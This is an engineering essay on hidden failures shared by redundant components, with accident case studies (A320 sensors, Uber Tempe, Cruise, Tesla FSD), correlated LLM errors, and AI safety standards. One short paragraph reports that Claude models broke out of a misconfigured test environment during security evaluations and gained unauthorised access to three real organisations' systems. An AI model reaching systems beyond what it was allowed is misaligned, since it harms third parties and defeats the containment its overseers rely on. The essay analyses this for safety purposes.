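Each detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians in every row, so the developers can't distinguish the rows by testing each detector separately. They have to run both detectors on the same pedestrians and count the pedestrians that both miss. Among 100,000 pedestrians, they would expect both detectors to miss 10 in the first row and 300 in the third.

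For hardware, engineers describe the overlap with the beta factor, β, which is the share of an item's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner. If each item fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.3, the first term is 0.003 and the second is 0.00005. Shared causes therefore account for nearly all the double failures, and adding the second item can't reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable the two items become. A tenth of the failures of NASA's three seals had a shared cause, so their beta factor was 0.1.

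Two detectors can overlap even if they have no parts in common, because some scenes are hard for any detector. Suppose 3 percent of scenes have glare or heavy rain. Each detector misses 30 percent of the pedestrians in those scenes and 0.1 percent in the others, which comes to about 1 percent overall. Even if the two detectors' misses within any one scene are unrelated, both miss about 27 pedestrians in 10,000. In general,

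P(both miss) = p² + Var(m)

Here m is the miss rate in a given scene, p is its average over all scenes, and Var(m) is its variance across scenes. Independence requires every scene to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee reached the same conclusion about software in a theoretical study. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites their study as showing that independence can't be assumed as a matter of principle.

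The overlap also depends on the site. The two detectors in this example share 27 percent of their misses, but at a site where only 3 scenes in 1,000 are hard, they would share 14 percent. An engineer who measures a beta factor for a pair of detectors in one town therefore can't assume that it holds in another.

### Two sensors that froze together

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was using the flight to check its systems. Three sensors on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The wings stall if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers normally limit it.

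Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water inside two of the three sensors froze during the cruise and stopped them at identical values, according to *Hands across the sea* by David and Sartorius (2011), who were senior investigators at the BEA, France's air accident authority. Albright's case study, which reproduces the BEA's findings, gives the angles as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal for cruising flight. The aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew.

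About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft to test the automatic limit. They did this at roughly 3,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specified 14,000. The computers didn't intervene, because the two frozen sensors still indicated a cruising angle. At 99 knots the third sensor, which was working, triggered a stall warning. By then the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up, and the captain lost control as he applied power. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the recording ended 62 seconds after the warning.

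The investigators also blamed the improvised check and the crew's lack of training for such flights. The crew flew slowly to test the safeguard, which created the danger that the safeguard was meant to prevent. In a paired analysis, the frozen sensors were the hidden failure and the slow flight was the second event.

#### How a healthy sensor loses the vote

David and Sartorius don't explain how the computers treated the healthy sensor. In an interim report, Germany's accident investigators (BFU, 2015) describe the logic on the larger A321, where two sensors also froze. The computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject any that differs by more than a set amount. As long as they accept sensors 1 and 2, they use only those two in later calculations.

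Suppose two of three sensors are stuck at 4 degrees and the true angle is 10. The average is 6, so the stuck sensors are 2 degrees away from it and the healthy one is 4 degrees away. When two sensors agree on a wrong value, the correct one is always twice as far from the average as they are, so the computers reject it first.

They did so on the A321, which was climbing near Pamplona in November 2014 with 109 people on board. The frozen sensors caused the opposite problem. The permitted angle shrinks as the aircraft flies faster, and it fell to 4.2 degrees while the frozen sensors were reading 4.5. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The fault display showed the third sensor, and the crew first switched off the unit connected to it, which changed nothing. Nobody was hurt, and the crew regained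 normal handling after technicians on the ground worked out that the other two sensors had probably frozen.

The manufacturer later examined all three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Analysts can't always find a shared cause even after a failure, so it is unwise to assume independence just because none has been identified.

US regulators have required new flight control computers or software for this family of aircraft to improve the detection of blocked sensors, including when several are blocked at once. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary, the purpose is to prevent an unwanted nose-down command, which was the danger near Pamplona but not at Perpignan.

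One sign of the fault had appeared in the Perpignan cockpit. One system calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it. The comparison revealed the fault because the second calculation didn't depend on the angle-of-attack sensors.

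#### Sensors that drift one at a time

Two sensors out of three can also fail for unrelated reasons if the first failure stays hidden. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* gives the example of a steering controller in which two drifted sensors outvote the good one. The full unit is a slightly altered version of a Thyssenkrupp product and has two microcontrollers with three sensors each. In the simulation, each sensor fails at its own random time.

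The first drifted sensor has no effect, but if a second one in the same group drifts, the car steers itself. In the study's model, this also happens if the second sensor shuts down after the first has drifted. One microcontroller acting on bad data is enough to cause it, so the second microcontroller does not protect against it. The second microcontroller protects only against the loss of power assistance, which requires failures on both sides.

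In the simulated failures, self-steering tended to happen much earlier than loss of assistance. The simulation used assumed failure rates, so its results are weak evidence of how often real cars steer themselves. But they show that a vote can fail even when the faults have no shared cause. More separation between the sensors would have helped at Perpignan. The steering unit instead needs a way to find the first drifted sensor before a second one fails.

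Majority voting is a poor choice for learned detectors that share their misses. If three detectors each miss 1 percent of pedestrians independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian about 3 times in 10,000. If each detector shares 30 percent of its misses with each of the others, that happens between 30 and 90 times in 10,000, depending on how often all three miss together. A single detector misses 100 in 10,000. The shuttle would do better to brake when any detector reports a pedestrian, although it would then stop for every detector's false reports.

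### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Long before engineers used learned components, they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a computer compares their results or takes a vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested such programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

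The versions shared failures even though the programmers had not copied each other's mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, attribute these failures to similar readings of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and similar ways of reasoning. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports that Hatton, in a partial replication with a different task, also found no independence. Hatton later showed that several versions can still be more reliable than one. Knight and Leveson's result is therefore an argument against multiplying the failure probabilities, but not against having a second version.

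*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI, using the original specification. They had five coding agents, running on 23 models, produce 48 programs in three languages. They found substantial common-mode failure, meaning that many programs failed together.

Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve language models on 224 problems, using five programming languages and three ways of writing the instructions. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement expected from independent programs.

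For example, suppose each program fails 10 percent of its tests. If five such programs were independent, a majority would fail about 0.9 percent of the time. With less than half of that improvement, a majority would still fail more than 5.4 percent of the time. The company would be paying for five programs to cut failures by less than half. That may be worthwhile, but it is much less than the elevenfold reduction the company might have expected.

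These studies are about programs that learned models write, not the answers the models themselves give in service. They apply directly to a designer who has one coding agent write both a controller and the monitor meant to catch the controller's mistakes.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

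| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard, and 97.5 percent of pairs on the second, agreed more often than chance.

These percentages show what share of double errors a comparison between the models would miss. Suppose two models are wrong on the same 5 percent of questions. If they agree on 60 percent of those, they give the same wrong answer on 3 percent of all questions, and a check for disagreement misses the error. On the other 2 percent their answers differ, which reveals that at least one of them is wrong. The percentages are not beta factors, because they don't show how often both models are wrong. Two models could rarely fail together and still give the same answer whenever they did.

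A pair of pedestrian detectors lacks even that protection, because when both miss the same person, each reports nothing and their outputs always match.

Using a different supplier reduced shared errors only modestly. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Typical pairs that shared neither company nor architecture still agreed on wrong answers about 40 percent of the time, three times the chance level.

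More accurate models had more of their wrong answers in common. On HELM, pairs of models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often. Replacing two mediocre models with two good ones will usually reduce the total number of errors, but comparing their outputs may catch a smaller share of the remaining cases in which both are wrong.

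Suppliers' names do not always reveal that two models make the same errors. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer both got about 22 percent of the questions in a test wrong when counting only the questions they both missed, and they gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Shared errors also make a language model less effective as a monitor. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade another's answers, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own supplier.

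They also simulated employers who use language models to choose job applicants. Each of 20 employers ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, whereas unrelated rankings would have left out about 0.3 percent. Part of that gap is legitimate, because any sensible employer would have ranked applicants who were a poor match for the job low. The same problem affects any comparison of two learned components' outputs, because they agree when both are right as well as when both make the same mistake, and only labelled answers can distinguish these cases.

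Researchers are still working out how to measure the overlap between image detectors' failures. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two measures that compare detectors object by object. This is more useful than scoring whole images, because whole-image scores don't show whether two detectors that each found four of the five people in a picture missed the same person. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents its results as a starting point and limits its conclusions to the datasets and models it tested. Neither paper provides a general number that a designer could use as a beta factor.

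### What two components can share

Two detectors can share a weakness through several routes, and a measure that closes one may leave the others open.

| Shared cause | Example on the shuttle | What could separate the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both suppliers used the same photographs, with few pedestrians at dusk | Photographs collected separately, with dusk included in one set |
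| Base model | Both suppliers started from the same pretrained network | A different starting network |
| Instructions for labelling | Neither set of labels counts a person on a scooter as a pedestrian | A separate review of the definition |
| Sensor | Both detectors use one camera, and its lens is dirty | A second camera or a radar |
| Difficult scene | Heavy rain hides the pedestrian from both cameras | A sensor that works in heavy rain |
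| Data link | A frozen image reaches both detectors | Separate links, and numbered images |

A different network can't help when the input no longer contains the necessary information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. Data centres keep copies of a file on different racks and power supplies so that one fault can't destroy them all. Language models that judge the same corrupted document aren't separated in this way, even if different companies built them, and having them debate the answer doesn't remove the shared fault.

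Using different types of sensors addresses more of these causes than using different networks. Possenti and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume independence for isolated environmental conditions, such as when direct sunlight blinds a camera but a radar still measures distances. They expect this assumption to fail when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them. It may also fail when bad weather coincides with a worn or shifted sensor, because the resulting data can look like an ordinary cluttered scene, and checks designed for single faults may miss the problem.

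The evidence for other kinds of diversity is weaker. In Kim and colleagues' data, changing the supplier or architecture reduced agreement on wrong answers by a few points. The second recogniser that Salay and colleagues recommended, built from different data, is a sensible way to deal with a gap in the photographs, but they did not measure its effect. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports that Bishop's work on software identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important source of common faults. If the same is true of labelling instructions, two teams that collect their own photographs but follow the same instructions may still produce detectors with the same weakness.

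### One item or two in a paired analysis

An analyst should treat two learned components as one item by default, and separate them only for weaknesses where there is evidence that they differ. The FAA's guidance has the same default for failures in aircraft.

The evidence is easier to get for a named weakness than for the detectors as a whole. Developers would need about 30,000 independent scenes without a double miss to show with 95 percent confidence that two detectors jointly miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. But if they already know that detector A misses people at dusk, they need to know only how well B detects people at dusk, because the paired analysis takes A's miss as given. If B finds all the pedestrians in 300 independent dusk scenes, its miss rate there is below about 1 percent by the rule of three, with the same confidence, and the analyst can enter B as a separate safeguard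 against that weakness.

If B misses 90 of the 300, the analyst should use 30 percent for B at dusk, whatever its average for the whole day. If nobody has tested B at dusk, the analyst should assume that it misses everyone A misses.

To account for shared weaknesses that nobody has named, the developers can run B on the pedestrians that A missed in testing. If B misses 30 of 100, the true share of A's misses that B also misses is probably between 20 and 40 percent. The analyst then adds a worksheet row for "both detectors miss," treats it as the failure of one item, and pairs it with the radar fault. In a fault tree, this row is an additional event that defeats both detectors at once, like the failure of the engine that drove both pumps in Rausand's fire-water system.

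The table applies these rules to several possible partners for detector A.

| Second component | Enter separately for | Treat as one item for |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of A on another computer | Computer faults | Every standing weakness, and camera faults |
| Different network, same photographs and camera | Weaknesses on which tests show that it succeeds | All other weaknesses, and camera faults |
| Different network and photographs, same camera | Weaknesses on which tests show that it succeeds | Untested weaknesses, glare, a dirty lens |
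| Network that uses radar, with its own training data | Camera faults and glare, and dusk if tests confirm it | A shared data link, shared labelling instructions, untested weaknesses |
| Language model that reviews another's answer from the same document | Errors that tests show it catches | Errors in the document, and untested types of question |

Retraining can make two detectors less independent than the developers have shown them to be. If both suppliers retrain on the same new photographs, each detector may miss fewer people, but a larger share of the remaining misses may be common to both. The developers therefore need to recount the cases in which both miss the same person after either detector is updated.

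## What do accidents with automated systems show?

Investigators have documented accidents in which an automated system had a weakness that nobody noticed until an everyday event exposed it. Most of these accidents required more than two conditions, and the investigators describe no earlier analysis that had identified the dangerous combination. They also didn't sort their findings into pairs, so the pairings below are an interpretation.

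### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driving system developed by Uber was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the system's record of the last seconds before the crash.

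| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
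| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. The software's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

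The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator until that second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision 17 times and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

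The operator was the remaining safeguard. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also cited the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

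#### The pairs in Tempe

Two of these conditions were hidden. One was the software's weakness with pedestrians away from crosswalks, which had presumably existed since that version was installed in the car. The other was the operator's inattention, which began with the trip. A camera was filming her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. The disabled Volvo braking was not hidden, since both companies knew about it, but it left the operator as the only backup.

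A pedestrian crossing the road exposed these problems, and Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely saw pedestrians crossing. A paired analysis would have covered the case where the software misjudged such a pedestrian while the operator was looking away. In that case nothing would have stopped the car, because the Volvo braking system was off.

The software's one-second pause is a weaker candidate for the second failure, because Uber's limits let the braking force build up only slowly. Even if the car had braked immediately within those limits, it would have been travelling at about 35 mph when it reached the pedestrian, by a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have been travelling at about 23 mph. The software spent the four seconds before the pause changing its label for the pedestrian, and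 that did more to make the collision unavoidable.

Uber's driving record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 crashes and incidents that the NTSB counted in the previous year and a half involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. But Uber required a second person in each car until about five months before the crash, so much of that record came from cars with a safeguard that the Tempe car lacked.

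### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned a technical report from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car kept moving because of three software errors. The software had incorrectly identified the woman's location, the point of impact on the car, and the car's own position.

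*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from the redacted Exponent report and a law firm's report published with it. The car's body blocked much of its laser scanners' view of the woman, and the software recorded a side impact. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

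The software could have moved the taxi as far as 100 feet, but the taxi stopped early because the woman's body made a wheel slip. According to the law firm's explanation, quoted by the car news site The Autopian, a diagnostic had indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor. So a mistaken diagnosis stopped the taxi from dragging her further, and the software never detected that someone was under the car.

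The hidden condition was that the software couldn't locate a person after an impact close to the car's body, and the Nissan's collision exposed it. Koopman doesn't say when this weakness began, but nothing broke that night, so it must have been there before the taxi set out. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles a month later, so the problem wasn't confined to one taxi.

This accident depended on more than two factors: the collision, the misjudgment of the woman's position, the error about the taxi's location, and a rule that let the taxi move without human approval. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over.

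A paired analysis could still have found the danger by treating the pull-over as a safety function. The analyst would assume that a collision had already happened, as the US military procedure requires for safety devices, and ask what happens if the car pulls over when it is wrong about where the person it hit is. One remedy would be to keep the car where it is until a remote operator has looked, and Koopman recommends a short wait of this kind.

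The first impact involved a different hidden weakness, in tracking people after a nearby collision. Koopman reports that the taxi could have avoided the woman completely by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. The software sent its braking command about half a second later. It had largely lost track of her after the Nissan hit her, although she was only a few feet away. A worksheet that covered only the pull-over would have missed this weakness.

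Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible, since Cruise wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a partly automated system that a driver must supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. Carscoops reports that the company then introduced a degradation detection system, a monitor meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough.

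The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether that monitor works. The alleged defect is that in poor visibility the monitor fails to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, which it estimated covered 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

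NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto reports that the agency is also examining six more, and quotes its statement that in several crashes FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, after a fatal crash the previous November. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

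NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still calls the defect alleged and says that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions were impairing FSD. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* goes further, saying the agency found that the monitor fails to warn drivers.

The letter asks Tesla for much of what a paired analysis would need:

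- which kinds of poor visibility the system can't recognise;
- how long it takes to recognise the others, and then to warn the driver;
- how many miles Tesla's vehicles have covered each month in each driving mode, without which nine crashes can't be turned into a rate.

The delay before a warning is an exposure time, but it lasts seconds rather than weeks. A car going 60 mph travels 264 feet in three seconds.

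If the allegation is right, the hidden failure is a monitor that doesn't respond to a blinded camera. The failure could have started when the monitor was introduced, if the gap has existed since then, or only when the car met glare, fog or dust that impaired the camera's view. An ordinary event, such as a slower car ahead, then exposes it.

In a paired analysis, analysts would have assumed that the sun had blinded the cameras without triggering the monitor, and asked who would respond to the car in front. The driver is the nominal backup, but a low sun can dazzle the driver too, and fog hides the car ahead from both the driver and the cameras. Even an attentive driver is therefore a weaker backup in these conditions than on a clear day. Radar would have been a more independent backup against glare.

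### AI evaluations in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The earliest incident was in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. No alarm revealed the problem, and Anthropic found it only in July, when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, as PBS reports. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The misconfiguration was the hidden failure, and an ordinary test run was the second event. In a paired analysis,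 analysts would have assumed that the environment was open and checked what else would keep a model inside it.

### The objection from hindsight

After any accident, people can pick out a hidden condition and a trigger. If a driver skids on ice and hits a wall, the hidden condition could be tyres without studs and the trigger could be the ice. Because this pattern fits every accident, finding it doesn't show whether paired analysis is useful.

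The objection is weaker under a stricter test for hidden conditions. The condition must have been a failure by a standard that someone held before the accident, the design must have relied on what failed, and nobody who could have acted can have known about the failure. The tyres do not meet this test because nobody had required studs. The frozen sensors in the 2008 A320 accident do, and so does the contaminated valve in the Lauda Air crash that led to the FAA's rule.

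CollisionWeek (2020) describes a similar case on a road. A Tesla using driver assistance hit a crash attenuator, a cushion that is meant to soften an impact and, like the standby pump, is idle until needed. The attenuator was already damaged and no longer worked. The highway patrol had failed to report the damage, and the NTSB found that the lack of a working attenuator made the driver's injuries worse.

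Analysts must choose the standard of comparison in advance so that they can't adjust it to suit the result. Koopman criticizes Exponent's report for comparing the taxi with a highly capable robot at some points and with a reasonable human driver at others.

The table applies the stricter test to the vehicle cases and also shows whether anyone is known to have listed the combination beforehand.

| Case | Fit with one hidden failure and one event | Listed beforehand? |
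|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Partial: two hidden conditions, a disabled backup that the companies knew about, and a pedestrian | Each part known, but NTSB describes no analysis that joined them |
| San Francisco, dragging | Partial: two errors of position, a rule allowing movement, and another driver's collision | Unknown, because both reports left safety engineering out of their scope |
| Tesla in poor visibility | Close, if the allegation is right, but the driver must also fail to respond | Unknown, though Tesla had built a monitor for impaired cameras |

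Anthropic's case fits closely too, on what the company has disclosed.

The Tempe crash is the best evidence that foresight was possible. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. In the eleven months to February 2018, it also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Uber therefore knew before the crash that pedestrians might jaywalk and that operators might not be watching, but it had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. An analyst could have covered the crash with the entry "software misjudges a pedestrian, operator not watching", without having to imagine a bicycle or a television programme.

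The San Francisco collision was harder to foresee. Cruise staff described tracking the pedestrian through it as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and few people would have predicted the exact sequence of events. But Cruise had built the pull-over for use after collisions, and its designers could have asked what it would do with wrong information without predicting how the collision would happen. Koopman argues that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering.

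An internal Tesla paper titled "Radar Saves Us" might settle whether the company had identified the pair of failures before the crashes. NHTSA has asked for everything related to the paper, which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. If the paper predates the crashes and describes cameras failing without a warning, Tesla had identified at least the hidden failure.

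Part of the objection still applies to the Tempe crash, because the analyst would have listed other dangerous pairs too. Uber would probably have dealt with every pair on a list of three, but on a list of three hundred, the one that killed someone might have stayed near the bottom. Accident reports can't show how long the list would have been, because they cover only the combinations that led to harm. Like Bajaj's collection of silent failures, they leave out the cases that nobody discovered.

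In a fairer test, companies would file their lists of dangerous pairs with a regulator before deployment, and investigators would compare the lists with later crashes and near misses. They could then count the accidents that involved no listed pair and the listed pairs that never caused trouble.

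## What do standards for AI in safety-critical products require?

Standards for AI in safety-critical products cover the ways a learned component can go wrong. But as far as their public texts and summaries show, none requires analysts to consider a learned component's hidden weakness together with a second fault. Most are drafts, guidance or due for revision, so the requirements may change.

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026. It adapts two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned.

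ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to AI in any industry's protective systems. India's standards body has published the full text free as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes methods without making them compulsory. A three-part successor, TS 22440, is in preparation:

- Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice.
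- Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a British one.
- Part 3 will give examples. Comments on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to the project listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

Two aerospace standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have had a joint committee on AI in aircraft since 2019. The committee presented a draft standard in a set of slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, it hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

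### Four questions for each document

ISO sells the full texts of ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448, so the answers below for ISO/PAS 8800 come from its free contents list, introduction and abstract. The answers for ISO 21448 come from *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier edition of the standard.

| Document | Failure analysis of the learned component? | How it classes an undetected wrong output | Combination with a second fault? | Monitoring or periodic tests? |
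|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, focused on insufficient performance | Insufficiency, unless a malfunction caused it | None listed, and hazard analysis is left to the vehicle level | Yes, field data and periodic review of the safety argument |
| ISO 21448, earlier edition | Yes, of hazards from inadequate performance | Performance insufficiency | None in Mohseni and colleagues' description | Suggests runtime monitors |
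| TR 5469 | Describes several methods but requires none | Closest to a systematic failure | Not directly, though it includes fault trees and common-cause analysis | Describes monitors and field records but requires neither |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, 2025 draft | Hazard assessment of the function, then controls on how developers build the model | Neither a latent fault nor an insufficiency | Left to existing aircraft standards | None on the committee's slides |

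The table omits TS 22440, whose requirements aren't final. It also omits UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, and the European aviation regulator's proposals on AI trustworthiness.

#### Road vehicles

ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Instead, each project builds an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that its system is safe enough. A developer could include a paired analysis in that argument, and a reviewer could ask for one, but nothing in the public text requires this.

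ISO/PAS 8800 applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI that acts as a safety mechanism, so it covers a learned monitor as well as the detector it checks. Its table of contents lists a safety analysis of the training data, an analysis based on test results, and a worked example of STPA. After deployment, developers collect field data, evaluate the risk, and validate and approve a retrained model again before releasing it.

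Field data can shorten the exposure time of a standing weakness, but only if the data include harmless misses, such as those after which the shuttle's radar brake made an emergency stop.

#### AI in protective systems generally

According to TR 5469, established functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report therefore gives an example of how to classify AI components, based partly on the methods they require. Class I components can follow existing standards, Class II components need additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III components. In one of the report's examples, a neural network that processes a car's camera images is Class II.

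The rest of the classification depends on what the component does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a safety-related system |
| A2 | Works within such a system without making automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the system |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function |

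One example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The shuttle's camera detector seems to fit that description if the company treats the radar brake as the safety function, since the brake has to act each time the detector misses a pedestrian. But level C is meant for AI whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The detector would meet that condition if the analyst assumes the radar brake works, but an analyst who assumes the radar is blind would put it at A1. The paired analysis therefore has to come before the classification, although TR 5469 doesn't require it.

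The report notes that "classifiers often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". It lists four things for designers of monitors to consider: which faults the monitor detects, how those faults show up in operation, how well different monitors perform, and what the system does after a detection. The list should also include how to detect that the monitor itself has stopped working.

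Its methods of failure analysis include fault trees, a process FMEA for finding sources of bias and other limits in training, and a version of FMEA for classifiers. It also suggests testing rare but high-impact events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. The shuttle's tests would then include more pedestrians at dusk, if someone had already identified dusk as a risk.

The advice on redundancy is less convincing. TR 5469 describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to make errors on the same test cases. The evidence on separately written programs and on language models from different suppliers suggests that such models will often make errors on the same cases. The report also recommends further differences between the models, including separate labelling rules, training data and sensors. It allows developers to argue that redundant networks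 have no common-cause failures and to support this with simulation, but a simulation can support the claim only for the scenes it includes.

#### Aircraft

The aviation draft limits where developers can use machine learning. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers must carry out a functional hazard assessment to determine how serious the loss or malfunction of each function would be. If the assessment leads to assurance level A or B, the two strictest, they can't use the standard. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from undiscovered weaknesses.

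Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. A model can therefore count as correct while still making mistakes. In Pai's "No Entry" sign example, a network that misses every faded sign might still meet its target for average performance.

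The committee allows a model to qualify with open problem reports, which are records of known problems that developers haven't fixed. If developers recorded a model's weakness with faded signs in such a report, the engineers who analyse the whole aircraft could find it and consider what would happen if the pilot were also inattentive. They would have no record of the weakness if it were hidden in the model's average performance.

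Sensors, graphics processors and other supporting hardware count as ordinary hardware that fails at random, so the usual calculations of failure rate and exposure time apply to them.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

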